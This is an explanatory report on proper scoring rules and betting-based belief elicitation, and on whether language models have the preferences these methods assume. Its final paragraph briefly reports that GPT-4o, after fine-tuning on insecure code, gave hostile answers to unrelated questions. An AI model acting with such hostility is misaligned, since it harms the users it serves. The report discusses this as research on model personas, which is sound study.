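# The assumptions behind incentive-compatible belief elicitation, and whether language models meet them

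## Credences, bets and language models

Belief elicitation means finding out, as a number, how likely a person thinks something is. Economists and psychologists do it in laboratories, and weather services do it whenever they ask a forecaster for a percentage. In incentive-compatible belief elicitation, the experimenter pays a reward that depends on the subject's answer and on what later happens, and chooses the reward so that an honest answer serves the subject best. The idea goes back to the British philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, who in the 1920s and 1930s proposed to infer people's beliefs from the bets they would accept. Researchers now try the same methods on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but it is far from clear whether the methods measure the same thing in models as in people.

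### Credence, and the trouble with asking

Belief elicitation aims to measure credences, which Titelbaum defines in *Precise Credences* as numerical degrees of confidence. By convention, they run from 0 to 1. For example, a television station might ask its forecaster for the chance of rain tomorrow. If her credence in rain is 0.7, she expects rain but isn't sure of it, and if her credences obey the rules of probability, her credence in a dry day is 0.3. These numbers describe her confidence, so a colleague with different charts might have a credence of 0.4 in rain without either of them having made a mistake. A credence doesn't have to be an opinion about probabilities. Titelbaum points out that children seem able to be more or less confident of things before they have any concept of probability.

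Experimenters want these numbers because behaviour alone often doesn't show why people acted as they did. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014) gives the example of a bargaining game in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. The proposer may make a generous offer out of kindness or because they expect the other player to reject a low one. Knowing what the proposer expected helps to tell these motives apart.

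The obvious way to find out what someone believes is to ask. Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021), in *Experimental methods*, list what can go wrong when people aren't paid for their answers. If the question is hard, people may give a round or convenient number instead of thinking it through. They may also distort their answers to look good to themselves or others, or to justify something they have already done. A forecaster with an audience may have strategic reasons to publish a number that differs from what she believes.

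Weather forecasts show that published probabilities can differ from the forecaster's credences. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) compared 14 months of the broadcaster's rain forecasts for 42 places in the United States with the weather that followed. Overall, the forecasts overstated the chance of rain, markedly so from April to September. Gizmodo's *Why Do We Force Weather Forecasters to Lie to Us?* blames the public for this "wet bias", and the usual explanation is that viewers mind carrying an unneeded umbrella less than getting soaked. The bias alone is weak evidence of deliberate misreporting, since forecasters who sincerely overestimated the chance of rain would produce the same record. Bickel, Floehr and Kim provide better evidence in *Comparing NWS POP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, where they report that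 the Weather Channel artificially avoids a forecast of 0.5. Forecasters must sometimes think rain and no rain equally likely, and on those days the published number cannot be their credence.

Paying people to report their beliefs honestly helps less in practice than one would hope. Charness and colleagues reviewed the experiments that compare elicitation methods, and found that unpaid questions seemed to do about as well as the more complicated paid ones. They suspect that subjects don't understand the payment formulas, so the incentive to be honest doesn't affect their answers. They also conjecture that simple payments would work better than unpaid questions, but very few studies have compared the two.

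"Doing well" could mean giving an accurate number or reporting what one believes. A weather forecaster can give an accurate number without believing it, or honestly report a foolish belief. Elicitation here aims to find out what the forecaster believes. The distinction matters for language models because it is easy to check whether they are accurate but hard to check what they believe.

### The forecaster's decision

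Decision theory provides the terms needed to explain when a payment rewards honesty. An event is something that may or may not happen, in this case rain tomorrow. An act is something the subject can do, and the forecaster's possible acts are the numbers she might report. Her report and whether it rains together determine the outcome, such as going home with £7. Utility is a number for how much she values an outcome. It need not rise in proportion to money, since a second million usually matters less to people than the first. Under expected utility theory, as the survey *Decision Theory* describes it, an agent should weight the utility of each outcome of an act by its probability, add up the results, and prefer the act with the highest total.

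From here on, a lottery is a gamble with known, objective chances, such as a draw from a bag of 100 balls in which the 70 red ones win £10. A bet on rain differs from a lottery because the forecaster isn't given the chances and has to judge them herself.

Now suppose the station pays her £10 times her reported chance of rain if it rains, and £10 times her reported chance of no rain if it stays dry. The higher the chance she reported for what actually happens, the more she earns. Suppose also that she values each pound equally, so maximising her expected utility means maximising her expected payment. Her credence in rain is 0.7.

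| Her report | Payment if it rains | Payment if it stays dry | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | £7 | £3 | £5.80 |
| 1 | £10 | £0 | £7.00 |

Under the station's payment scheme, she does better by claiming to be certain. Healy's *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides on belief elicitation, shows that under such a scheme anyone with a credence above one half should report 1, and anyone with a credence below one half should report 0.

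A method is incentive-compatible when reporting the true credence is the subject's best option by her own preferences. The formulas known as proper scoring rules achieve this for a subject who values each extra pound equally. So whether a payment scheme is incentive-compatible depends on the subject's preferences as well as the scheme. An experimenter rarely knows a subject's utility function, so Schlag and colleagues require the truth to be the single best report under every utility function the experimenter considers possible, whatever the subject believes. Many schemes meet this requirement when the only possible subjects are people who value each extra pound equally, but some of these schemes fail when the subject might also dislike risk.

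### Reading credences off bets

Ramsey and de Finetti started from choices. De Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the rate at which that person would swap a sum that depends on the event for a sure amount. The textbook chapter *Probabilism* illustrates this with a bet that pays £1 if it rains at noon tomorrow and nothing otherwise. If *x* is your credence in rain, the expected payoff is *x* × £1 + (1 − *x*) × £0 = £*x*, so £*x* is the most you should pay. Conversely, if the most you would pay is 70p, your credence is 0.7. The chapter compares this with weighing a lump of iron, which has no number written in it but balances against a certain number of standard weights, as a belief balances against a price.

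A forecaster buying a bet has a motive to understate the highest price she would pay, but drawing the sale price at random removes it. The experimenter asks for her highest price, then draws a price and sells her the bet at the drawn price if it is below the one she named. Suppose the bet is worth 70p to her. If she names 80p and the draw is 75p, she overpays, and if she names 60p and the draw is 65p, she misses a bargain. Naming 70p avoids both. Schlag and colleagues trace this method to work by Becker and others in 1964. They note that the price she names equals her credence only if she is risk neutral, meaning that she values a gamble at its expected payment.

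Betting prices also give a reason for credences to obey the rules of probability. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain would pay 60p for a bet that returns £1 if it rains, and another 60p for a bet that returns £1 if it doesn't. Exactly one bet will pay out, so she is certain to lose 20p. Theorists call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

The price a person accepts for a bet reflects more than their belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* lists several difficulties. A person may refuse to bet at any price, or have different prices for buying and selling. A dollar means more to a poor bettor than to a billionaire, so their prices can differ even when their beliefs agree. De Finetti suggested keeping the sums small, but Ramsey observed that people may not bother about trifles. A bet can also affect the outcome, as when a large bet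 that you will sleep well tonight keeps you awake. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended, but the money would then have been worthless to him, whatever he had staked. *Probabilism* concludes that the betting idea is indefensible as a definition of credence.

Ramsey had already seen a way to do without money. Find an event the subject does not care about for its own sake, such as the fall of a coin, and two outcomes of which she prefers one. If she is indifferent between getting the better outcome on heads and getting it on tails (with the worse one otherwise), her credence in heads is one half. Gambles on that event then serve as a ruler for how much she values other things. Once outcomes have utilities, her other credences follow. Suppose she is indifferent between having *A* for certain and a gamble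 that yields *B* if *X* is true and *C* if it is false. Then

P(*X*) = (u(*A*) − u(*C*)) / (u(*B*) − u(*C*)).

Suppose a person assigns utility 10 to a laptop (*B*), 7 to a camera (*A*) and 0 to getting nothing (*C*). If she is indifferent between getting the camera for certain and getting the laptop only if it rains, her credence in rain is (7 − 0)/(10 − 0) = 7/10. The formula's only inputs are her utilities, which measure how much she wants each outcome.

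Philosophers today mostly treat betting as one sign of a credence among several. Titelbaum describes credence as a state with many connections, to evidence and emotion as well as to choice, and a disposition to bet sensibly is only one of them. But measuring credences with bets still requires a subject with preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with an idealised Zen monk who forms beliefs about the world but has no preferences. If he were offered the £1 bet on rain, no price would reveal his credence, though he may have a definite view about the rain. One reply is that such a monk is harder to imagine than it seems, since he would still prefer truth to falsehood. Even if that is right, the bet relies on a different preference, for having the pound.

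### What a language model is

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token. Tokens are words or parts of words. To write an answer, the program picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

The calculation depends on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. Large models have billions of them. In the first stage of training, pre-training, the developer adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting each next token in an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues text plausibly, but it might continue a question with more questions. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights again, using example answers, human ratings or automatic checks, until the output reads like a helpful assistant's. Developers then usually leave the weights fixed while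 people use the model.

The prompt is the text a user or researcher supplies. It goes into the context window, the text the program can take into account at one time, along with whatever the program has written so far. One set of weights can serve thousands of conversations at once, so this report uses "instance" to mean the weights together with one particular text in the context window. Two instances with the same weights may give opposite answers because their texts differ.

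For each token the program first computes a raw score, called a logit. A standard formula turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

probability of token *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

*T* is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are the only likely answers to a question about rain, and the logit for "yes" is higher by 0.85. With the same weights and prompt, the probability of "yes" is about 0.85 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.70 at 1, and 0.60 at 2. Researchers usually read the probabilities at a temperature of 1, which is a sensible convention, but the arithmetic does not make this figure a degree of belief about the weather.

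### Three ways to get a number

A researcher who wants the model's counterpart of the forecaster's 0.7 can use those token probabilities directly, by asking the model for a one-word answer to whether it will rain and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This requires access to the logits, which commercial model providers often restrict. The probabilities are also for words, so some of the spread between tokens may reflect phrasing ("Yes", "Probably") rather than uncertainty about rain. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the final probabilities depend on that reasoning.

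Verbal report is a simpler method, in which the researcher asks the model for a percentage and it outputs, for example, "70%". This is equivalent to asking human subjects for a probability without paying them for accuracy. It raises a similar worry about where the number comes from, because post-training rewards answers that people approve of or that pass automatic checks. If the sampling temperature is above zero, repeating the question may also produce a different number.

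The researcher can also offer choices among bets. Healy defines a person as having a belief of *p* in an event if they are indifferent between a prize if the event happens and the same prize with an objective chance of *p*. So the prompt describes a choice between a bet that pays £10 if it rains tomorrow and a lottery that pays £10 with a chance that rises in steps from 50% to 80%. The researcher notes where the model's answers switch from the bet to the lottery. A switch at 70% would be the counterpart of a credence of 0.7.

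If the three kinds of evidence disagree, we have a reason to trust the forecaster's bets, because she wants the £10 and a misleading choice reduces her chance of getting it. The model's choices, like its verbal report, are strings of tokens produced by the same calculation, and the £10 is a phrase in the prompt. The choices may still form an orderly pattern that reflects something stable in the model, but we would need a further argument to say that the pattern comes from wanting the prize.

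Methods for eliciting beliefs from people rely on assumptions about their preferences. When a forecaster reports a probability of rain to win a prize, the experimenter assumes that she wants the prize, values it equally whether or not it rains, and has no other reason to care about the weather or the number she reports. Each assumption is either true or false of her, and if one is false, her report will mislead in ways the experimenter can work out. A language model may not have the preference that an assumption describes. The assumption would then be neither true nor false, which philosophers call presupposition failure. A remark about the present king of France fails in the same way, because France has no king. While a model's preferences are in doubt, it is unclear what its reports and its choices among bets measure.

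## How a proper scoring rule works and what its proof assumes

The television station's payment scheme rewarded the forecaster for claiming to be certain. A proper scoring rule uses a different formula, under which she does best by reporting her credence. The best known is the quadratic rule, which goes back to a 1950 paper by the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Schlag and colleagues call it by far the most used rule for eliciting probabilities. The proof that it rewards honesty takes a few lines of algebra, but applying the proof to a real forecaster requires several assumptions about her.

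### The quadratic rule

Let *p* be the forecaster's credence in rain and *r* the chance of rain she reports. The quadratic rule gives her a score of

1 − (1 − *r*)² if it rains, and 1 − *r*² if it stays dry.

If we count rain as 1 and a dry day as 0, the rule starts from 1 and subtracts the square of the distance between her report and what happened. Weighting the two scores by her credence gives an expected score of

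*p*[1 − (1 − *r*)²] + (1 − *p*)[1 − *r*²].

Multiplying out gives 1 − *p* + 2*pr* − *r*², which we can rearrange as

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)².

The forecaster can only affect the last term, since the rest contains nothing but her credence. That term is a square, so it lowers her expected score whenever *r* differs from *p*, and vanishes when they are equal. Her credence is therefore the single best report, which makes the rule strictly proper. With a credence of 0.7, her options look like this:

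| Her report | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

Under the station's old scheme, each step towards 1 gained her as much if it rained as it lost her if it didn't. Under the quadratic rule, each further step gains her less if it rains and loses her more if it doesn't. Moving from 0.7 to 0.9 adds only 0.08 if it rains and subtracts 0.32 if it stays dry, so at a credence of 0.7 the move lowers her expected score.

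The station can multiply the scores by any positive amount, such as £10, or add a fixed sum without changing which value of *r* gives the highest expected score. Healy notes that this sum can differ between rain and no rain.

### The logarithmic rule and the general recipe

Under the logarithmic rule, the score is ln *r* if it rains and ln(1 − *r*) if it stays dry. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the rule back at least to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. The expected score is *p* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*). As *r* rises, the expected score changes at the rate *p*/*r* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*), which is positive when *r* is below *p*, zero when they are equal and negative when *r* is above *p*. So the expected score is again highest only when the report *r* equals the belief *p*.

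The logarithmic and quadratic rules penalize mistakes differently. At a credence of 0.7, the expected logarithmic score is −0.61 for an honest report, −0.69 for a report of 0.5 and −0.76 for a report of 0.9. Overstating the chance of rain by 0.2 therefore lowers her expected score about twice as much as understating it by the same amount, while the quadratic rule penalizes the two errors equally. If she reports 1 and it stays dry, her logarithmic score is minus infinity. No experimenter can impose an infinite penalty, so in practice the rule needs a floor, and Schlag and colleagues point out that with a floor it is no longer strictly proper.

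There are infinitely many other strictly proper rules, and one method produces them all. If the forecaster's report is fixed, her expected score plotted against her credence is a straight line, running from the dry-day score at a credence of 0 to the rainy-day score at a credence of 1. Under the quadratic rule, a report of 0.5 gives a flat line at 0.75, and a report of 0.9 gives a line that climbs from 0.19 to 0.99. The forecaster wants the report whose line is highest at her actual credence.

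Let *G*(*p*) be the expected score of someone who has credence *p* and reports it. For the quadratic rule, *G*(*p*) = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*). This curve is strictly convex, meaning that it bends upward everywhere. The line for each report touches the curve at the credence equal to that report and lies below it everywhere else, so a forecaster who misreports has a lower expected score than if she had reported her credence.

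This works for any strictly convex curve. If *G*′(*r*) is the slope of the curve at *r*, the rule pays

*G*(*r*) + (1 − *r*)*G*′(*r*) if it rains, and *G*(*r*) − *rG*′(*r*) if it stays dry.

The expected score of a report *r* is then *G*(*r*) + (*p* − *r*)*G*′(*r*), which is the height at *p* of the tangent to the curve at *r*. A strictly convex curve lies above each tangent line except where they touch, so the best report is *p*. Conversely, every proper rule comes from a convex curve. Each report's expected score is a straight line in *p*, and under a proper rule the honest report's expected score is the height of the highest line at each credence. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex. The logarithmic rule comes from the curve *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

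The computer scientist John McCarthy published the first general result of this kind in 1956, for events with finitely many outcomes (*Proper scoring rules for estimation*, 2025). Hendrickson and Buehler used convex analysis to generalise it in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (1971). In the same year, the statistician Leonard Savage developed the version for subjective probabilities that economists usually cite. Gneiting and Raftery later proved a simpler theorem that covers forecasts of any kind of quantity, and their proof is essentially the argument about lines and curves above.

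### A report as a bundle of yes-or-no decisions

A theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish connects probability reports to choices. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) explains it with the example of Alice, who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The table shows her utility for each outcome.

| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the umbrella | −1 | −2 |
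| She leaves it at home | −4 | 0 |

If her credence in rain is *x*, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of *x* − 2 and leaving it has −4*x*, so taking it is better when *x* is above 2/5. If she leaves it and it rains, she is 3 units worse off than she could have been, and if she takes it and it stays dry, she is 2 units worse off. Dividing these losses by their total, 5, gives 3/5 and 2/5.

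Any choice between acting and not acting on an event reduces to this form, with a threshold *q* above which the person should act, a loss of 1 − *q* for failing to act when the event happens, and a loss of *q* for acting when it doesn't. Scoring a credence by the loss it leads to would be proper but not strictly proper, because credences of 0.5 and 0.9 both make Alice take the umbrella and so always earn the same score.

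Suppose now that she doesn't know which decision she will face, and every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If it rains, she loses 1 − *q* at each threshold above her credence *x*, and adding these losses up gives

∫ₓ¹ (1 − *q*) d*q* = (1 − *x*)²/2.

If it stays dry, she loses *q* at each threshold below *x*, which adds up to *x*²/2. These losses are half the penalties in the quadratic rule. The quadratic score therefore summarizes how well a credence would serve someone who might face a decision at any threshold. It also matches the method from the last section in which the experimenter sells a bet at a random price. If all prices between 0 and £1 are equally likely, naming a maximum price of *r* for a £1 bet on rain earns an expected profit of *p*²/2 − (*r* − *p*)²/2, so misreporting lowers the expected profit by half as much as it lowers the expected quadratic score.

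Other proper rules give some thresholds more weight than others. The logarithmic rule weights each threshold by 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is largest near 0 and 1. Levinstein gives the example of the chance that your house burns down next year, where a credence of 0.01 would justify paying far more for insurance than a credence of 0.0001, but the quadratic rule hardly distinguishes them. For decisions about picnics, he recommends a rule with more weight in the middle, since it hardly matters whether the chance of rain is 4% or 6%. A rule is strictly proper only if every interval of thresholds gets some weight. If no threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 had any weight, a forecaster with a credence of 0.7 could report 0.65 without worsening their expected score.

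Schervish (1989) proved in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* that his method of comparing forecasters includes all proper scoring rules and all simple choices between two actions as special cases. Experimenters can therefore check a person's reports against their choices, since someone who reports 0.7 should act at every threshold below 0.7 and at none above it.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the test to language models. They gave each model a table of past cases with a yes-or-no outcome and asked about a new case. In one prompt, they asked for a probability and stated the quadratic rule. In separate prompts, they asked for a yes-or-no decision at nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and stated the penalty for each kind of error. The hardest tables described each case by five features,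 and the easiest included no features.

A model's decisions imply a credence only if it switches from yes to no exactly once as the threshold rises. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in every case when it wrote out some reasoning first, and in 82% to 90% of cases, depending on the number of features, when it didn't. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, also without reasoning, did so in 71% of cases on the easiest tables and 45% on the hardest. When a model switched only once, Sun and colleagues compared the threshold at which it switched with the probability it reported. The two matched more closely for GPT-5.5 with reasoning than without.

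This consistency suggests that a model uses the same estimate for both tasks, but not that it wants a high score. A program that calculated the frequency from the table and then followed each prompt's instructions would also pass the test.

### What the proof assumes about the forecaster

Whether a scoring rule is proper depends only on its formula. Gneiting and Raftery's theorem concerns expected scores and doesn't depend on how forecasters behave. To tell whether a proper rule is also incentive-compatible, we need to know when the subject most prefers the report with the highest expected score.

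The proof for the quadratic rule has three steps. The first is to write the value of a report as *p*[1 − (1 − *r*)²] + (1 − *p*)[1 − *r*²], the second is to rearrange this to show that it is highest at *r* = *p*, and the third is to conclude that the forecaster will report *p*. The second step is algebra and assumes nothing about the forecaster, but the first and third rely on five assumptions.

1. She wants more of the payoff. The last step needs this, because it moves from "this report has the highest expected score" to "she will give this report". If she didn't care about the score, every report would be equally good to her.
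2. She maximises an expectation and values the payoff linearly. The formula multiplies each score by its probability and adds the results, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 has to be worth as much to her as a rise from 0.8 to 0.9. A forecaster who dislikes risk would report something closer to 0.5, where the two scores are more alike.
3. She has one probability function. The formula uses *p* for rain and 1 − *p* for no rain, and it uses the same *p* whichever report she is considering.
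4. The payoff is worth the same to her in both states. The formula adds a score she gets on a rainy day to a score she gets on a dry day as if they were in the same currency. If she had more use for money when it rains, she would do best to exaggerate the chance of rain.
5. Nothing else she cares about turns on the event or the report. The score is the only thing in the formula. It has no term for viewers who complain when an unexpected shower soaks them.

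The third assumption contains two claims. The first is that her credences obey the rules of probability. De Finetti used the quadratic rule itself to argue that they should. The bettor from the last section had a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. If she reports both numbers and receives a squared penalty on each, her total penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. If she had reported 0.5 and 0.5, it would have been 0.50 in either case. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, recall de Finetti's proof that this argument and the betting argument rule out the same sets of credences, and they give conditions under which other strictly proper rules can replace the quadratic one. These arguments are that a person's credences ought to obey the rules of probability, but an experimenter needs them to actually do so.

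The second claim is that her report doesn't affect the event. Schlag and colleagues state this, and Levinstein makes a similar assumption about actions. It holds for the weather, but it may not hold for a manager who reports the chance that her own team will meet a deadline. She can report 1 and then make sure the team finishes on time, which earns her the maximum score and reveals little about what she believed beforehand.

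The fifth assumption is stronger than the proof needs when the forecaster's stake is in the weather rather than in her report. Suppose she also owns an umbrella shop that makes £500 when it rains. This adds *p* × £500 to the value of every report, so it doesn't change which report is best. The shop matters only if the second assumption also fails, for example because she values an extra pound less on days when the shop has made her richer. A stake in the report can change her best report even if she values every pound equally. For example, if viewers blame her for low numbers, the amount of blame depends on *r*.

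### What changes when the prize is a lottery

Experimenters often drop the second assumption by making the score the probability of winning a fixed prize. If the prize is £10, a forecaster who reports 0.7 has a 91% chance of winning it if it rains and a 51% chance if it stays dry. She can only end up with £10 or nothing, so it no longer matters how much she would value £5. The logarithmic rule can't be used this way because its scores have no lower limit, so they can't be turned into probabilities between 0 and 1.

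Payment in chances replaces the old assumption with a new one. The forecaster must combine her own credence in rain with the chances the experimenter states, and treat her report of 0.7 as a 79% chance of winning (0.7 × 91% + 0.3 × 51%). This is a form of the reduction of compound lotteries. Each report then comes down to a single chance of the prize, so she only has to prefer a higher chance to a lower one and doesn't need to follow expected utility theory in general. Healy shows that the quadratic rule needs this new assumption to work however the experimenter rescales it. He also shows that the experimenter can avoid the assumption with a list in which each row offers a choice between the bet on rain and a lottery, if the experimenter pays her according to her choice in one randomly selected row.

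Whichever method the experimenter uses, the other four assumptions remain.

### Understanding the rule

All five assumptions, and the one that lottery payment adds, are about what the forecaster prefers or believes, not whether she can work out which report is best. She might satisfy every one and still give the wrong number because she misread the formula.

The two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. Suppose her credence is 0.7 and she reports 0.95. She may enjoy taking risks, in which case the second assumption is false of her and 0.95 may be the right report given her preferences. Or she may think that the quadratic rule works like the station's old scheme, in which case the report is a mistake given her preferences. A clearer explanation of the rule should change her report only if she has misunderstood the rule.

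Small errors also cost her little, so she doesn't have much reason to study the formula. With a top payment of £10, reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7 costs her 10p in expectation. Switching to another rule won't solve this, because Schlag and colleagues prove that any other proper rule with the same range of payments penalises small errors less than the quadratic rule does at some credences.

Experimenters can avoid this difficulty by telling subjects that honesty is the best strategy. Sun and colleagues did this with language models by stating the quadratic rule in their prompt and adding that reporting one's true subjective probability gives the highest expected score. A model then doesn't need to do the algebra, but it is harder to tell what the scoring rule contributes. A model that simply followed the prompt's request for an honest probability would give the same answer if no score were offered.

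They also tested optimisation separately from estimation, by giving GPT-5.5 the probability and asking only for the decision with the lower expected cost. The model reliably chose the right action with reasoning, but did so in only 87% to 90% of cases without it. Poor estimation can't explain these errors, and Sun and colleagues suggest that the model has difficulty with the optimisation itself. If so, a report or choice that departs from the theory may reflect a model's arithmetic errors rather than its preferences.

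## What would make such an assumption true or false of a language model

An assumption about a subject's preferences is false if the subject has preferences that violate it. If the subject has no preferences of the relevant kind, the problem is presupposition failure, because the assumption presupposes that such preferences exist. An experimenter who knows how a subject's preferences violate an assumption can often correct the subject's report, but this correction isn't possible if the subject has no such preferences.

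### An investor, a thermostat and a language model

The assumption that the subject values the prize equally in both states could be false if the event is a stock market crash. A risk-averse investor who keeps most of her savings in shares would value an extra £1,000 more after a crash, say twice as much as in normal times. Her credence in a crash is 0.2. The experimenter looks for her matching probability, the chance *m* at which she is indifferent between a lottery for £1,000 and receiving £1,000 if the market crashes. If £1,000 in normal times has a value of 1, the bet on a crash is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 to her. The lottery can pay out in either state, so it is worth *m* × (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = 1.2*m*. The two are equal when *m* is 1/3. An experimenter who assumed equal values would therefore put her credence at 1/3, but could calculate the correct figure of 0.2 after learning that she values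 the prize twice as much in a crash.

A thermostat that turns on the heating below 19°C doesn't rank sums of money, whatever the market does. A hermit who has no use for money values £1,000 equally in both states, at zero. Offered £1,000 or a loaf of bread, he takes the bread. The equal-value assumption is true of him, but the assumption that he wants the prize is false. The thermostat doesn't value £1,000 at zero, because it doesn't compare money with anything else, so there is nothing in it for either assumption to describe.

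Unlike the thermostat, a language model will answer if we ask whether £1,000 would be worth more after a crash, and it will usually pick one of two bets. Its answers might express a preference, or they might only reproduce the way people write about money. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that such answers have no literal meaning, because literal meaning requires intentions of a kind that models cannot plausibly have. If so, a model that outputs "I would take the bet" isn't reporting a preference. But the output can still be evidence about the model because it is behaviour, just as a rat's turn to the left is evidence about the rat. Some philosophers think behaviour is all we need to attribute a preference.

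### Prediction as the test

Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this view to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). According to Beckmann and Butlin's summary in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Lederman propose that a chatbot in a given conversation wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that its behaviour also depends on goals that the prompt sets.

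On this account, an experimenter can give a model the preference that an elicitation method needs. If the prompt offers £1,000 for a correct bet and asks the model to win as much as it can, we may predict its choices best by supposing that it wants the money and values it equally in both states, in which case the equal-value assumption is true. If the prompt adds that the model is an investor whom a crash would ruin, we may predict its choices better by supposing that it values money more after a crash, in which case the assumption is false.

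The best argument for interpretationism is that we attribute beliefs and desires to people in much the same way, based on what they do and say rather than what happens in their brains, and these attributions work. The view also doesn't require us to settle whether models are conscious. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that under this view even very simple creatures can have attitudes such as belief and desire.

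DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that interpretationism attributes too many mental states to artificial systems. We can predict a thermostat perfectly by supposing that it wants the room at 19°C. An interpretationist can reply that the rule "turn the heating on below 19°C" predicts the thermostat just as well, so supposing a desire adds nothing to the prediction. Even if we grant the thermostat a desire about temperature, we have no reason to attribute one about money, because it would behave the same without it.

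The reply doesn't help as much with a language model that follows instructions. The model chooses winning bets when told to win money and losing bets when told to lose it. We could say either that it wants whatever the prompt tells it to want, or that it wants to be helpful and the money is a detail of the task. Both descriptions predict the same choices unless the prize conflicts with the request, for example if the prompt offers £1,000 for ignoring the user's question. If the model only wants to be helpful, the prize gives it no reason to report honestly.

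Predicting a model's answers well may also not be enough to show that it has a belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026) find in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that a single inferred number predicts many of a capable model's answers, but they accept that a sceptic could grant this and still deny that the number is a belief.

### Looking inside the network

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, consider bets and quadratic scores and conclude that neither works on language models. It isn't clear that models have preferences. We can promise a model a payment, but it can't receive one, and it might not care about money even if it could. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model's behaviour gives us less evidence than a person's choices do, but that we can see and alter every number in the network, whereas the brain is hard to read.

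They therefore propose to look for an internal representation of truth, a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and that helps to determine the output. Researchers search for one with a probe, a separate small program that receives the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes for each token) but not the prompt. They train the probe to tell true sentences from false ones. A successful probe might still have latched onto something other than truth, so Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

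- accuracy, meaning that it tends to mark true sentences as true;
- coherence, meaning that it respects logic, so that it doesn't mark both a sentence and its negation as true;
- uniformity, meaning that it works in the same way across subjects, from geography to arithmetic;
- use, meaning that the model relies on it to produce its output.

These standards apply to beliefs, but we can extend the approach to the investor's assumption. We would look for a quantity in the activations that represents how good an outcome is, check that changing it changes the model's choices, and then compare its value for £1,000 after a crash with its value for the same amount in normal times. If the values differed, the assumption would be false. If we found no such quantity, a representationalist would suspect presupposition failure, though the search might have missed it.

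Some evidence suggests that models have quantities of this kind. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Gilg and colleagues (2026), who found a pattern in a model's activations that tracks how much the model favours a task. The pattern was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email. The finding concerns tasks, not money, so a model might have preferences that the assumptions could apply to but none about the prize on offer.

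Interpretationists object that people successfully attributed beliefs and desires to each other for millennia without looking inside anyone's head. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this, but defend looking inside as the better source of evidence for models, not as a requirement on every account of belief. Activations can also carry information about truth without amounting to a belief. If a model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with what is true, a probe could extract that information from the desires. Requiring that the model use the representation as a belief helps here, since an experimenter can alter the representation and see whether the outputs change as a change of belief would predict. Representations may also not be enough for a mind. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the main conditions for representing the world,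 but they find the evidence on stable goals and dispositions to act only suggestive.

### Preferences of a character

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan describes what language models do as role play. On his account, a model can play a distribution of characters at once. Suppose a prompt reads "You are an investor and someone offers you a bet on a crash." The text fits both a cautious investor and a reckless one. Each sampled token makes some characters more likely and others less likely, and a second run from the same prompt may settle on a different investor.

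If preferences belong to the character, "she values £1,000 equally in both states" is like a claim about someone in a novel. It can be true in the story without being true of whatever produced the story, just as a novelist can write a convincing miser without being one. So the equal-value assumption might be true of the investor in the text but result in presupposition failure when applied to the program. The role-play view also explains why a sentence in the prompt can change a model's apparent preferences so easily. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) develops a related view on which talk about chatbots involves a fiction.

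The main objection is that some characters seem too stable to be passing fictions. The helpful assistant that post-training produces appears by default in conversations of every kind. Beckmann and Butlin also discuss experiments in which researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of insecure code, after which it gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. They take this as evidence of a second stable character, which the training had made easier to reach. They call such a stable and recognisable set of beliefs, values and traits a persona.

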